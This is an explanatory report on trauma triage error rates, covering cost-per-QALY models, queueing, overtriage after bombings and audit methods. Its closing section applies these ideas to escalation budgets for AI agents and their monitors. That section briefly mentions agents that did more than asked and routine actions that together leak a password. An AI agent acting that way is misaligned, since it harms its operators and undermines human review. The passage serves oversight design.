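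| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Misses | False alarms | Extra false alarms per miss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 20 | 90 | |
| 90% | 20% | 10 | 180 | 9 |
| 95% | 35% | 5 | 315 | 27 |
| 99% | 70% | 1 | 630 | 79 |

Raising sensitivity from 90 to 95 percent avoids 5 misses and adds 135 false alarms. Choosing to do this implies that a miss is at least as bad as 27 false alarms. Stopping there instead of going to 99 percent implies that a miss is less bad than 79 false alarms. The number of false alarms added per miss avoided also depends on prevalence. If only 50 of the 1,000 patients were seriously injured, going from 90 to 95 percent would avoid 2.5 misses and add about 143 false alarms, or 57 for each miss avoided.

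The 95 percent row just meets the familiar limits of 5 and 35 percent, if the 35 is a false-positive rate. The two percentages have different denominators, so dividing 35 by 5 does not show that a miss is seven times as bad as a false alarm. The row contains 63 false alarms for every miss, but that is not the relative harm either, because it compares the errors that remain. The choice of criteria depends on how many false alarms the last step adds for each miss it avoids. A system that weighted a miss seven times as heavily as a false alarm would stop at 80 percent and miss the other 20 percent, because going to 90 percent adds 9 false alarms per miss avoided.

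### What a false alarm costs

Using the formula requires values for both costs. *The Cost Of Overtriage* (Newgard, Staudenmayer and colleagues, 2013) estimated part of C_false from the records of 301,214 injured people whom 94 ambulance agencies took to 122 hospitals in seven regions of the western US. The researchers added up the costs of the ambulance, emergency department, hospital stay and any transfer, and adjusted for age, injuries, vital signs and treatment. Among patients with minor injuries, care at a Level I center cost $4,833 more than at a hospital without a trauma center, in 2008 dollars.

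Of the patients in these regions who met none of the field triage criteria, crews took about a third (85,155 people) to Level I or II centers. The choice often depended on the patient's preference or which hospital was closest. Sending all of them to hospitals without trauma centers would have saved an estimated $136.7 million a year, or 40.6 percent of acute care costs in the seven regions, and sending half would have saved $67.4 million. An earlier study, *Large cost savings realized from the 2006 Field Triage Guideline* (2012), estimated the national savings from less overtriage under the updated guideline at $568 million a year.

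The regional figure probably overstates what a system would save. A trauma center pays for much of its staff and equipment whether or not a particular patient arrives, and the researchers could not tell how much of the price gap came from those fixed costs. They also assumed that other hospitals could absorb the patients.

C_false also has to be weighed against the cost of a miss, and the study did not measure outcomes. It assumed that only seriously injured patients gain from a trauma center. About 2 percent of the patients who met no criterion (5,173 of 248,342) were seriously injured. Taking all of them to a trauma center would make sense under the threshold formula only if a miss were at least 47 times as costly as a false alarm.

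### Weighing cost against survival

Economists usually put both errors on one scale by using the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of a QALY. Economists then ask how much each extra QALY costs.

A US model from 2016 did this for three strategies, using data on 79,937 injured adults in six western regions.

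| Strategy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate sensitivity | 71.2% | 66.5% |
| Practice at the time | 87.2% | 64.0% |
| High sensitivity, in line with national policy | 98.6% | 17.1% |

Practice at the time cost $88,000 per QALY gained compared with the moderate strategy, within the model's limit of $100,000. The high-sensitivity strategy cost $1.3 million per QALY. Across the six regions, it would have saved 3.7 more lives a year and cost $8.78 million more in the first year, or about $2.4 million per life saved.

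Most of that gap comes from the shape of the curve. Moving from the moderate strategy to actual practice adds 16 points of sensitivity and 2.5 points of false positives. Moving from actual practice to the high-sensitivity strategy adds 11.4 points of sensitivity and 46.9 points of false positives, which is about 26 times as many false alarms for each miss avoided as in the first move.

In *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries*, Pollard, Fuller and colleagues (2022) drew on the American model to build one for England. They simulated 25,000 patients with the ages and injuries of a Dutch ambulance population, in which about 9 percent had an ISS of 16 or more. The model covers only people injured closer to a local hospital than to a major trauma center, since crews usually take the others to the major center anyway. It assumes that a seriously injured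 patient treated only at a local hospital is 25 percent more likely to die within 30 days and 64 percent more likely to die during the rest of the first year.

To get realistic trade-offs, the researchers used nine sets of criteria that Newgard, Hsia and colleagues had tested on American patients in *The trade-offs in field trauma triage*. Three were worse value than some mixture of the others, so the table gives the remaining six, with each cost measured against the row above. The last column is calculated from the accuracy figures and the model's prevalence of 8.9 percent.

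| Sensitivity | Specificity | Cost per extra QALY | Extra false alarms per miss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4% | 88.6% | | |
| 57.0% | 80.0% | £25,039 | 3 |
| 64.2% | 76.1% | £27,311 | 6 |
| 87.5% | 62.8% | £27,624 | 6 |
| 90.4% | 58.4% | £35,791 | 15 |
| 99.8% | 2.5% | £77,477 | 61 |

NICE, the body that judges value for money for the National Health Service, usually accepts £20,000 per QALY and sometimes up to £30,000. The best tool at £20,000 identifies only 28.4 percent of serious cases, and the best at £30,000 identifies 87.5 percent, so both fall short of 95 percent. The £30,000 threshold also implies that one miss is as bad as somewhere between 6 and 15 false alarms, well below the 27 in the invented example.

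A miss is worth so few false alarms because, in the model, most seriously injured patients survive at either hospital, and about a third of those sent to the wrong one transfer later. Raising sensitivity from 64.2 to 87.5 percent sends about 2,080 more seriously injured people per 100,000 patients straight to the major center and gains about 500 QALYs. Each avoided miss is worth roughly a quarter of a year of healthy life, or £7,200 at the higher price per QALY. If we attribute all the extra spending to false alarms, each costs about £1,160, so avoiding one miss is worth about six false alarms.

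The ranking of the tools is fragile. The best and worst differ by only 0.016 QALYs per patient, about six days of full health. When the researchers ran the model once with every input at its average value, the cost of the 87.5 percent tool rose to £33,026 per QALY, above NICE's upper limit. They prefer the results in the table, which average 2,000 runs with varied inputs, because the model's outputs do not change in proportion to its inputs.

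### The same values applied to English tools

This model is part of the UK Major Trauma Triage Study, for which experts also wrote three new triage tools: one that favors specificity, one that favors sensitivity and one that balances the two. In *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)*, Fuller, Baird and colleagues (2026) tested these and 19 older tools on the ambulance records of 2,607 adults in four English trauma networks. The British panel defined serious cases as patients who would benefit from faster care at a major center, and 3.1 percent of injured adults met that standard.

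All three new tools and an older one, the Trauma Score, were on the best available curve. No other tool did better at the same sensitivity. The last three columns below are calculated from the study's counts.

| Tool | Sensitivity | Specificity | Serious cases found per 1,000 patients | False alarms per 1,000 patients | Extra false alarms per extra case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma Score | 10% | 99% | 3 | 8 | |
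| Specific | 37% | 95% | 12 | 47 | 5 |
| Balanced | 58% | 87% | 18 | 126 | 12 |
| Sensitive | 72% | 76% | 22 | 235 | 24 |

The specific tool is therefore best for anyone who would accept about 5 to 12 false alarms to find one more serious case. The paper gives the range as 6 to 16, which would fit a prevalence of about 2.4 percent better than the 3.1 percent it reports.

A planner who considers one miss as bad as 10 false alarms should choose the tool with 87.5 percent sensitivity in the economic model, but the one with 37 percent sensitivity among the English tools. The main reason is that serious injury was about a third as common in the English data, so avoiding each miss causes more false alarms. If prevalence there were 8.9 percent, the same planner would choose a more sensitive tool. A single sensitivity target therefore can't suit both populations, even if everyone agrees on how bad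 each error is.

### Where the two sides disagree

Clinicians often start from the harm of a miss without putting a number on it. *Effectiveness of a two-tiered trauma team activation system*, for example, ranks sensitivity above specificity but doesn't estimate how much more a miss should count. The economic models do estimate this, but some of their assumptions probably understate the harm. In the English model, a major trauma center improves survival but not survivors' quality of life, so the model leaves out any disability that a better hospital would have prevented. The model also gives patients who transfer later the full benefit of the major center, although Pollard and colleagues say that those who go there directly are thought to do better.

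Fuller and colleagues argue for the tool with high specificity. They calculate that, at a prevalence of 3.1 percent, 20 percent of patients who meet its criteria are serious cases, compared with 2 percent of those who do not. They consider the American target of 95 percent sensitivity unrealistic for crews who see a patient early, in poor conditions and without tests. The most sensitive tool they tested found 72 percent of serious cases. They also expect crews' judgment to catch some of the cases that written criteria miss, since studies suggest that judgment generally raises sensitivity and slightly lowers specificity. They tested the tools only on recorded data, so they could not confirm this effect for these tools.

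Other evidence suggests that the most specialized care mainly benefits a minority of patients. *Identifying trauma patients with benefit from direct transportation to Level-1 trauma centers* predicted that only 22 percent of patients with an ISS above 15 would benefit from going directly to a Level I center. Those with head injuries or signs of shock stood to gain the most. But the paper compared Level I centers with Level II centers, which have much the same clinical capabilities, so its result is weak evidence about patients who go to hospitals with no trauma service.

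The most important assumption is about patients with an ISS of 9 to 15. The main English analysis assumes they gain nothing from a major trauma center, so taking any of them there counts as overtriage. Pollard and colleagues also tested the assumption that these patients get part of the survival benefit that more severely injured patients get. If they get a quarter of it, the best tool at £30,000 per QALY becomes the one with 99.8 percent sensitivity and 2.5 percent specificity, which sends nearly everyone to the major center. If they get three quarters, that tool is also the best at £20,000 per QALY.

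The result changes so much because there are many such patients. In the records from the seven western US regions, 31,170 people had an ISS of 9 to 15 and 12,382 had a higher one. Newgard and colleagues acknowledge that trauma centers might prevent some complications and missed diagnoses in less seriously injured patients, but say nobody has demonstrated such benefits. Until someone measures them, part of the argument about how much overtriage to tolerate is about which patients count as overtriaged.

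The English results also depend on what the health service pays. Major trauma centers receive an extra £2,819 for a patient with an ISS of 16 or more and £1,466 for one with an ISS of 9 to 15. If both payments fell to a quarter of those amounts, the best tool at £20,000 per QALY would have a sensitivity of 90.4 percent instead of 28.4. The payments are set nationally and don't change with how busy a center is.

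### Why false alarms cost more when the team is busy

An unnecessary call is more likely to delay another patient's care when the team is busy, so a false alarm does more harm as the number of other patients rises.

Consider an invented hospital with one trauma team. Each call occupies the team for 30 minutes on average, calls arrive at random, and the team takes patients in order of arrival. If b is the share of time the team is busy, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait. It assumes that the lengths of calls vary widely, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution:

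Average wait = 30 minutes × b / (1 − b)

Four serious cases arrive every 10 hours, and the number of false alarms varies.

| False alarms per 10 hours | Matrix overtriage | Time busy | Average wait | Extra waiting by serious cases per added false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 7.5 minutes | |
| 4 | 50% | 40% | 20 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| 8 | 67% | 60% | 45 minutes | 25 minutes |
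| 12 | 75% | 80% | 120 minutes | 75 minutes |

The last four false alarms do six times as much damage, per call, as the first four. The overtriage rate alone doesn't show this, because if serious cases and false alarms both doubled from four to eight, the rate would stay at 50 percent while the average wait would rise from 20 minutes to 120.

Real hospitals do better than this. They have more than one surgeon, and a team can leave a patient with a broken wrist when someone arrives bleeding. False alarms can still delay care for serious cases, because the team needs time to find out that a patient who looked as if they might be seriously hurt is not.

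The threshold should therefore rise with the load. A system that counts a miss as 27 times as bad as a false alarm on a quiet day should take patients with at least a 3.6 percent chance of serious injury (1/28). If crowding makes a false alarm three times as bad, the ratio falls to 9 and the threshold rises to 10 percent (1/10). A miss may also do less harm when the trauma center is overloaded, because the center has less to offer the patient, and that would raise the threshold further.

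### Overtriage after bombings

The 2014 manual's tolerance of overtriage does not extend to mass casualty events, which produce more patients than a hospital can treat at once. The best-known data on the danger of overtriage in these events come from terrorist bombings.

In *Terrorist bombings. Lessons learned from Belfast to Beirut*, Frykberg and Tepas (1988) reviewed 220 incidents with 3,357 casualties. They compared overtriage with critical mortality. Overtriage was the share of patients sent to a hospital or evacuated who were not critically injured, and critical mortality was the share of critically injured survivors who later died. The two rates rose together, and the link accounted for about 85 percent of the variation between major incidents.

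*Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings* (Frykberg, 2002) updated the comparison with ten bombings or groups of bombings. Overtriage ranged from 8 to 80 percent and critical mortality from 0 to 37 percent, and the two had a correlation of 0.92. After the Guildford pub bombings in England in 1974, 2 of the 24 patients sent for immediate care were not critically injured, and all 22 critical patients survived. After the 1983 attack on the US Marine barracks in Beirut, 77 of the 96 patients sent for immediate care were not critically injured, and 7 of the 19 critical patients died.

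Frykberg attributes the correlation to a rush of patients with minor injuries, which keeps doctors from finding and treating the few who need immediate care. Undertriage does not seem to account for the deaths, since he found almost no reports of it in these bombings. But the correlation rests on ten data points, some based on very few patients. One of four critical patients died after the bombing at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and one of three after an attack on a US military mess hall in Cu Chi, Vietnam.

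The circumstances also differed in ways that could affect both rates. In Beirut and Cu Chi, medical staff had to evacuate casualties over long distances because there was little care nearby. That raises overtriage and delays treatment, whether or not overtriage is itself harmful. Six of the seven people who died in Beirut had waited more than six hours for rescue and treatment. Frykberg acknowledges the problem of isolated sites. Leaving out those two attacks lowers the correlation only to about 0.90, so they don't create the pattern on their own, but eight incidents are too few to separate the effect of overtriage from everything else that varied.

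A simulation study, *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (2007), tested the explanation more directly. It modeled critical and noncritical patients passing through a limited number of emergency bays and operating rooms, with critical patients more likely to die the longer they waited. More overtriage could raise critical mortality, lower it or have mixed effects, depending on what had caused the increase. This would be expected from the trade-off between the two errors, because looser criteria fill beds with people who can wait but also identify critical patients whom stricter criteria would have left waiting. Overtriage can also rise because fewer of the casualties are critical, which reduces competition for operating rooms.

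In every scenario, the number of critical patients relative to treatment capacity affected mortality more than overtriage did. In an earlier simulation by Hirshberg and colleagues, which Frykberg cites, outcomes did not improve when overtriage fell from 50 to 25 percent. The first rows of the queue table suggest that a hospital with spare capacity would benefit little from such a cut.

The simulations weaken the claim that overtriage alone drives deaths after a bombing, but they don't weaken the case for controlling it when capacity runs short. Frykberg recommends sorting casualties in the open, away from the hospital and the blast site, and then screening them again at a second site so that only those who need a hospital are sent to one. The second check can remove many false alarms without requiring the first triage officer to be stricter, which would risk leaving critical patients behind.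 Because the second check takes time, it is worth adding only when the hospital would otherwise be the bottleneck.

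## What trauma systems achieve and how they change their rates

A target derived from costs still has to be achievable for crews and hospitals. *Under-Triage and Over-Triage Using the Field Triage Guidelines for Injured Patients* (2022), a systematic review of 17 studies, shows how far American crews were from the usual targets before the 2021 guideline. It measures undertriage as the missed fraction and overtriage as the false-positive rate.

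Eight of the studies tested the whole guideline. Some researchers recorded where crews took patients. The others used the records to work out where each patient would have gone if crews had always applied the written criteria.

| | Criteria applied strictly on paper | Actual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Undertriage | 1.6 to 34.8% | 10.5 to 72.0% |
| Overtriage | 64.2 to 87.4% | 9.9 to 48.2% |

The ranges are wide partly because the studies counted different things. The 1.6 percent is a share of patients who died in the hospital; in the same study, triage missed 8.9 percent of patients with an ISS of 16 or more. The 72.0 percent comes from older adults and the 34.8 percent from children. The study of children found only 28.0 percent overtriage on paper, a figure the review's summary range leaves out. The studies in the two columns also mostly tested different editions of the guideline (2011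 on paper, 2006 in practice), but few criteria changed between them.

Researchers applied the 2011 criteria strictly to a group of patients from the 2011 cohort in Oregon and Washington. Undertriage fell from the 33.8 percent seen in practice to 8.9 percent, and overtriage rose from 12.2 to 64.2 percent. About 33 in every 1,000 of these patients were seriously injured, so strict use of the criteria would have avoided 8 misses per 1,000 patients and added about 500 unnecessary trips, or roughly 62 for each miss avoided. Crews who use their own judgment instead of the full list miss many serious cases but avoid a much larger number of unnecessary trips.

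### Whether both targets can be met together

Let T be the limit on matrix overtriage, with p for prevalence and m for the missed fraction, as before. The highest false-positive rate that a system can have and still meet both targets is:

f = p(1 − m)T / [(1 − p)(1 − T)]

With 5 percent undertriage and 35 percent matrix overtriage, f is 5.7 percent at 10 percent prevalence and 1.7 percent at the 3.3 percent prevalence of the Oregon and Washington patients.

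*Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme for adult trauma patients* (Kang, Jung and colleagues, 2022) quotes two American measurements of the guideline in practice. The table applies those measurements and the strict reading of the 2011 criteria to a population in which 10 percent of patients are seriously injured.

| | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Matrix overtriage |
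|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to meet both targets | 95% | 5.7% | 35% |
| Practice, earlier US study | 85.8% | 31.3% | 77% |
| Practice, later US study | 66.2% | 12.2% | 62% |
| 2011 criteria applied strictly | 91.1% | 64.2% | 86% |

No other row comes close to the first. With the accuracy in the second row, matrix overtriage would fall to 35 percent only if about 40 percent of patients were seriously injured, and crews would still miss 14 percent of the serious cases. Kang and colleagues studied a Korean trauma center with an unusually favorable mix of patients, 35 percent of whom had serious injuries. Even there, the first three steps of the guideline missed 30 percent of serious cases, and matrix overtriage was 48.6 percent.

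If the 35 percent limit refers to the false-positive rate, meeting both limits is more achievable. The rates in the earlier US study meet that limit, but not the one for undertriage. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* claims that no inclusive trauma system (one in which every hospital has a role) anywhere in the world meets the undertriage limits with acceptable overtriage. The arithmetic makes this claim plausible. The 38 American centers met both targets as a group, but only under STAT, the more lenient method.

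### Poor criteria and criteria not followed

A hospital can miss a patient because its criteria don't cover that patient, or because staff didn't act on a criterion the patient met. The remedies differ, so a hospital that wants to reduce undertriage needs to know which failure is more common.

*Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®* covers three years at a Swiss hospital that had adopted the German criteria for calling its trauma team. Staff failed to call the team for 80 of 406 seriously injured patients (19.7 percent). Of those 80, 72 met at least one criterion, including all seven who died. The study calculates that full compliance would have reduced undertriage to 2.0 percent (8 of 406). That figure assumes staff would still have called the team for another 15 seriously injured patients who met no criterion. If staff had relied on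 the criteria alone, they would have missed 23 patients, or 5.7 percent.

*Evaluation of Prehospital Undertriage in Relation to Trauma Team Activation* (Düsing, Hagebusch and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite at 12 major centers in Germany and Switzerland. The study followed 3,754 patients, 261 of whom had an ISS of 16 or more. Ambulance crews there decide whether to call the trauma team, and they did not call it for 40 of the 261.

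| | Missed in practice | Missed if staff applied the criteria strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss hospital | 80 of 406 (19.7%) | 23 of 406 (5.7%) |
| 12 German and Swiss centers | 40 of 261 (15.3%) | 60 of 261 (23.0%) |

The abstract by Düsing and colleagues gives 26.2 percent for the last figure, but that is the share of all patients who met a criterion. Crews called the team 974 times and would have called it 983 times under the guideline, yet they found 20 more serious cases than they would have by following the criteria. Enforcing the criteria at these centers would probably have made triage worse. The patients crews missed had a median age of 80, none had a systolic pressure below 90, and 42.5 percent had an isolated brain injury. These centers seem to need better criteria for older people with head injuries, whereas the Swiss hospital needed its staff to follow its existing criteria.

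Hospitals can use old records to estimate the effect of changing a criterion, but the rates they compare must have the same denominator. The Swiss researchers simulated dropping the criterion for people in a car or truck that had crashed at 50 km/h or more or was badly deformed. They report that overtriage would fall to 62.4 percent, which is a share of the patients with lesser injuries whom the team had met (656 of 1,052). The matching figure before the change is 86.8 percent (913 of 1,052). The hospital's actual overtriage rate of 76.3 percent is not comparable because it is a share of team calls (1,052 of 1,378). Matrix overtriage would fall from 74.6 percent (913 of 1,224) to 68.4 percent (656 of 959).

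The change would still have avoided 257 unnecessary calls, but it would have missed 8 more serious cases. It therefore makes sense for a hospital that considers a miss less than 32 times as bad as a false alarm. The simulation covers only patients the team had met, so it doesn't show how many of the 72 neglected patients would also have lost their only criterion.

*Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan* tested a change in the other direction at a regional trauma center. Under the national criteria, patient factors cannot trigger a team call on their own. The criteria missed 44 of 384 seriously injured patients, or 11.5 percent, and 33 of those 44 met only a patient factor. Letting these factors trigger the team would reduce undertriage to 2.9 percent. Matrix overtriage would rise only from 81.1 to 81.9 percent, but there would be 223 more unnecessary calls,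 about 7 for each miss avoided. That is a good ratio compared with the other changes in this section. The criteria would then meet the undertriage target on paper, but overtriage would be more than twice the limit.

### What adherence means in Norway

Norwegian hospitals used to write their own trauma triage criteria. A 2010 study found 156 different variables in use, none of them shared by every hospital. National criteria followed in 2015. *Adherence to national trauma triage criteria in Norway* (Hoås, Majeed and colleagues, 2024) surveyed all 38 trauma hospitals about whether they used them. Of the 35 that replied, 34 said they used the national criteria, and 28 had documents that matched the national wording exactly. The departures were minor, such as a breathing-rate limit of 28 instead of 29.

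Those figures describe hospitals' written criteria. The researchers found no relation between a hospital's adherence and its error rates, which is unsurprising when nearly every hospital has the same list. Having the list does not mean staff act on it. In Tromsø, for example, most undertriaged patients had met a national criterion. Hoås and colleagues also cite a review in which ambulance crews' adherence to triage protocols ranged from 21 to 93 percent.

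Many Norwegian hospitals can't easily investigate the problem. Twelve of the 35 did not document which criterion had led to each call, and 25 did not document who had requested it.

Simpler procedures may help. The American College of Surgeons (2022) reports that its field guideline was redesigned in 2021 partly because crews considered earlier versions too complex. The Swiss study describes work by Escobar and colleagues at a children's hospital, where undertriage fell from 15 to 5 percent after staff began checking the criteria in a standard way as they registered each patient. Allowing nurses to call the team was a crucial part of that change.

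### Tiered activation

An unnecessary call to a limited team takes fewer staff from other work than a call to the full team, so a hospital can call a team for more patients. Adding a limited team doesn't make anyone better at recognizing serious injuries. In Stavanger, undertriage fell after the hospital added a smaller team, if a call to either team counts as a response. Hoås and colleagues report that undertriage rose again after the hospital went back to one team, and that the Stavanger researchers concluded that two tiers had given better care. Still, only 3 of the 35 Norwegian hospitals in the survey used tiers. Four others had special teams for groups such as older patients or those with brain injuries.

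Results for two-tier systems depend heavily on which patients are counted. *Effectiveness of a two-tiered trauma team activation system at a level I trauma center* (Abu-Aiada, Quint and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the first ten months of a two-tier system in southern Israel. Patients with certain injuries or abnormal vital signs got the full team, and those with only a worrying type of accident got the limited one. The researchers defined major trauma as an ISS above 15, direct transfer to an operating room, or a critical procedure in the emergency department. Undertriage was 14.7 percent (41 of 278) and matrix overtriage was 25.7 percent (82 of 319).

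The overtriage figure is among the lowest in the literature and appears to be within the College's range, largely because 60 percent of the patients in the calculation had major trauma. The false-positive rate was 44 percent (82 of 185). If only 10 percent of patients had had major trauma, the same accuracy would have produced a matrix overtriage of 82 percent. The hospital had no record of the team level for 224 of its 687 patients, including 60 with an ISS above 15. Abu-Aiada and colleagues call the undertriage rate of 14.7 percent "not considerably higher" than the 5 percent limit, although it is almost three times as high. They expect both rates to improve as staff gain experience.

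### Prediction models

A statistical model can weigh several signs at once, whereas a list of criteria can usually be met by a single sign. *The advanced machine learner XGBoost did not reduce prehospital trauma mistriage* compared two kinds of model, logistic regression and XGBoost. Logistic regression gives each sign a fixed weight and adds up the weights. XGBoost builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, which lets it capture more complicated patterns.

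Both models used blood pressure, breathing rate, coma score and age to predict an ISS above 15. The researchers set each model's threshold to aim for at most 5 percent undertriage. If they couldn't reach that target, they chose the threshold with the lowest undertriage that kept overtriage, measured as the false-positive rate, below 50 percent. They repeated the procedure 1,000 times for each size of training set. In the Swedish data, both models missed about 31 percent of serious cases, with a false-positive rate of about 32 percent. In the American data, both missed about 40 percent, with a false-positive rate of about 46 percent. XGBoost needed records from about 71,000 American patients to give stable results, while logistic regression needed about 1,800.

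The likely reason is the data rather than the algorithm. The researchers sorted each vital sign into a few broad categories, and 98 percent of the Swedish patients fell into the same category for blood pressure. Even a very flexible model can't separate patients whose inputs are identical. The result is little evidence about models with richer information, and the researchers advise against XGBoost only when the predictors are few and categorical.

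The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was 0.725 for both models in Sweden. Slides from ACOEP (2023), an American college of emergency physicians, give 0.72 for one sign added in the 2021 guideline, a heart rate higher than the systolic blood pressure. The studies used different patients, but the similarity suggests that four coarse variables can add little. If a model's risk scores followed bell curves of equal width in the two groups of patients, meeting both targets at 10 percent prevalence would require an area of about 0.99, or 0.92 if the 35 percent limit is a false-positive rate. To meet the targets, a model would need much better information from the scene, whatever algorithm it used.

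### The audit cycle

Hospitals improve their rates by reviewing cases and measuring their rates before and after each change. A practical schedule is to review cases every month, calculate rates every quarter and revise the criteria only when the rates support a change.

In the monthly review, staff read the charts of patients who may have been missed and record which criterion, if any, each patient met. This separates misses caused by the criteria from misses caused by staff not following them. The manual calculation from the Washington State Department of Health is a poor measure of undertriage, but it is useful here because it measures compliance with the criteria.

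Changing a triage system in reaction to individual cases can do harm. *Beyond the Cribari Grid* (Trauma System News, 2015) quotes the surgeon David Kashmer on a large Level II center that changed its system because staff had not activated the trauma team for one older patient who met the criteria. Overtriage rose sharply, as expected, but undertriage rose too. The new protocol was very complicated, and new criteria would not necessarily correct a failure to follow the old ones.

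Kashmer recommends statistical process control, a set of methods for telling a real change from random variation. Its basic tool is the control chart, on which staff plot the rate for each period around a long-run average P. For a rate with n patients in its denominator, the usual limits are:

P ± 3 × √(P(1 − P) / n)

A point usually needs an explanation only if it falls outside the limits. A hospital with a missed fraction of 5 percent and 60 serious cases a quarter should expect three misses a quarter. Its upper limit is 13.4 percent, so it would need nine misses in a quarter to exceed it. If the true rate doubled to 10 percent, the chance of nine or more misses in any one quarter would be only about 14 percent. Hospitals therefore also look for long runs on one side of the average, such as eight points in a row, but with quarterly data a run that long takes two years.

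To decide how long to wait after a change, Kashmer uses a formula in which p is the current undertriage rate and δ the change that the hospital wants to detect:

n = p(1 − p)(2 / δ)²

With a rate of 4 percent and a change of 2 percentage points, n is 384. He says that takes about three months at 125 activations a month. This is too optimistic, because the formula gives the number of patients needed to estimate one rate to within 2 points, while judging a change means comparing two rates, each with its own random error. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 4 to 2 percent, a hospital needs about 1,140 patients in each period, or nine months before the change and nine months after it at the same pace. Only patients in the rate's denominator count. For the missed fraction, that means 1,140 serious cases, which many hospitals would not see in a decade.

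A hospital can't wait that long for every decision, so it has to rely partly on compliance and on testing proposed criteria against old records. Compliance responds faster to changes and is measured over more cases. Hospitals in the same region can also pool their cases.

Revised criteria may take years to reach crews. Hoås and colleagues report that only 17 percent of US states had adopted an earlier revision of the field guideline when researchers checked, and another 61 percent used an older or different protocol. Improvements can also fade. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 281,268 injured patients in a large regional system, undertriage fell by 15.2 percent immediately after new field criteria came into use, then rose by 2.4 percent a year for five years. At that pace, about 70 percent of the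 initial gain would have disappeared by the end, and a hospital or region that stopped measuring after the first year would have missed most of that loss.

### Whether meeting the target saves lives

Jammula and colleagues tested the 5 percent threshold using matrix undertriage and found no difference in mortality below it. The odds ratio was 1.06 (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.33), so the result does not exclude a modest effect in either direction.

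In Michigan, by contrast, many patients who met the criteria for a full trauma team did not get one. Tignanelli, Vander Kolk and colleagues (2018), in *Noncompliance with American College of Surgeons Committee on Trauma recommended criteria*, examined 51,792 patients with an ISS of 5 or more at 29 Level I and II centers. They had data on four of the six criteria for which the College then required a full team, including low blood pressure and a coma score below 9. Of the 6,080 patients who met at least one of the four, only 66 percent got the full team. Compliance was lowest for low blood pressure, at 51 percent.

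The paper's best-known result is that, among patients who met a criterion, 30 percent of those who were undertriaged died, compared with 21 percent of the others. That comparison is misleading, as the counts show.

| Patients who met at least one criterion | Number | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 4,041 | 1,057 (26%) |
| No full team, ISS above 15 | 728 | 217 (30%) |
| No full team, ISS of 15 or less | 1,311 | 84 (6%) |

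Only the patients in the second row count as undertriaged, and all of them had high scores. The 21 percent combines the other two rows, which include many people with lesser injuries. Among everyone who met a criterion, 15 percent of those without the full team died, compared with 26 percent of those with it. Staff tend to call the full team for the sickest patients, so this difference doesn't mean the team is harmful, but it does make the 30 percent much weaker evidence.

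The comparison between hospitals is stronger evidence. After adjustment for age, sex, race, ISS, coma score and transfusions, the odds of death were 20 percent lower at centers with above-average compliance (odds ratio 0.8, p = 0.02). Tignanelli and colleagues acknowledge that higher compliance may simply be a sign that a hospital does everything better.

Both studies can be right, because they measure different things. In Michigan, 88 percent of the undertriaged patients met none of the four criteria, and only 4 percent of those patients died. The other 12 percent accounted for half of the deaths among the undertriaged. A hospital could therefore halve its undertriage rate by calling the full team more often for alert, stable patients with high injury scores, without changing its response to patients who met a criterion. Its matrix rate might drop below 5 percent with little effect on deaths.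 The matrix rate also varies with the number of minor injuries in the count, which would further weaken any link with mortality.

Other findings fit this explanation. At the centers that Düsing and colleagues studied, 5 percent of the undertriaged patients died within 48 hours, compared with 10 percent of those who got the team. The two undertriaged patients who died were aged 90 and 95. *Being Narrow Minded Is Not Always Bad* (2018), a study of Pennsylvania's trauma registry, concludes that efforts to reduce undertriage predict mortality better if they focus on patients who need emergency interventions. Such patients are more likely to die in any case, so the better prediction does not prove that a full team would have saved them.

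Following the criteria would also add relatively few false alarms. Tignanelli and colleagues calculate that full compliance in Michigan would have given the full team to another 728 seriously injured patients and 1,311 patients without serious injuries. That is fewer than two extra false alarms for each miss avoided, and about 15 extra false alarms a year at each center.

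## Setting an error budget for an AI agent's escalations

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools that can, for example, run commands, edit files or change a database. Most of its actions are harmless, but a few could destroy work or leak a password, and its operator wants a human to see those first. Escalation means that the agent, or a monitor watching it, stops and asks a human to decide. Escalating too rarely lets serious cases through, while escalating too often uses up the reviewers' time.

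An error budget sets a limit in advance for each kind of error, along with a way to measure the errors and a consequence for exceeding the limit. For example, an invented company's agents take 100,000 actions a month, 1,000 of which need a human. The agents escalate 2,800 actions, 950 of which need a human.

| | Needed a human | Did not need one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 950 | 1,850 | 2,800 |
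| Not escalated | 50 | 97,150 | 97,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The missed fraction is 5 percent (50 of 1,000), matrix overtriage is 66 percent (1,850 of 2,800) and the false-positive rate is 1.9 percent (1,850 of 99,000). Matrix undertriage is only 0.05 percent (50 of 97,200) because its denominator includes many harmless actions, just as a hospital's includes many patients with minor injuries. The budget should therefore limit the missed fraction instead.

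### Choosing the unit

The company can count single actions, sequences of actions or whole tasks. Single actions are the easiest to work with, because a check can stop them before they run and there are plenty to measure. But *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. For example, reading a password file and uploading a report may each be routine, but together they could be a leak.

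Counting sequences deals with that problem, but someone has to define where each sequence starts and ends. Whole tasks are closest to what users care about. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked, and this behavior is easier to see across a whole task. But a verdict on a finished task comes too late to prevent harm.

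The missed fraction also depends on whether it is measured by action or by task. Suppose the 1,000 serious actions fall in 500 tasks, two in each, and the agents have an independent 5 percent chance of missing each action. If a task counts as caught only when both actions are escalated, the agents would miss 9.75 percent of the tasks, about twice the action-level rate. If one escalation is enough, they would miss 0.25 percent, a twentieth of the action-level rate.

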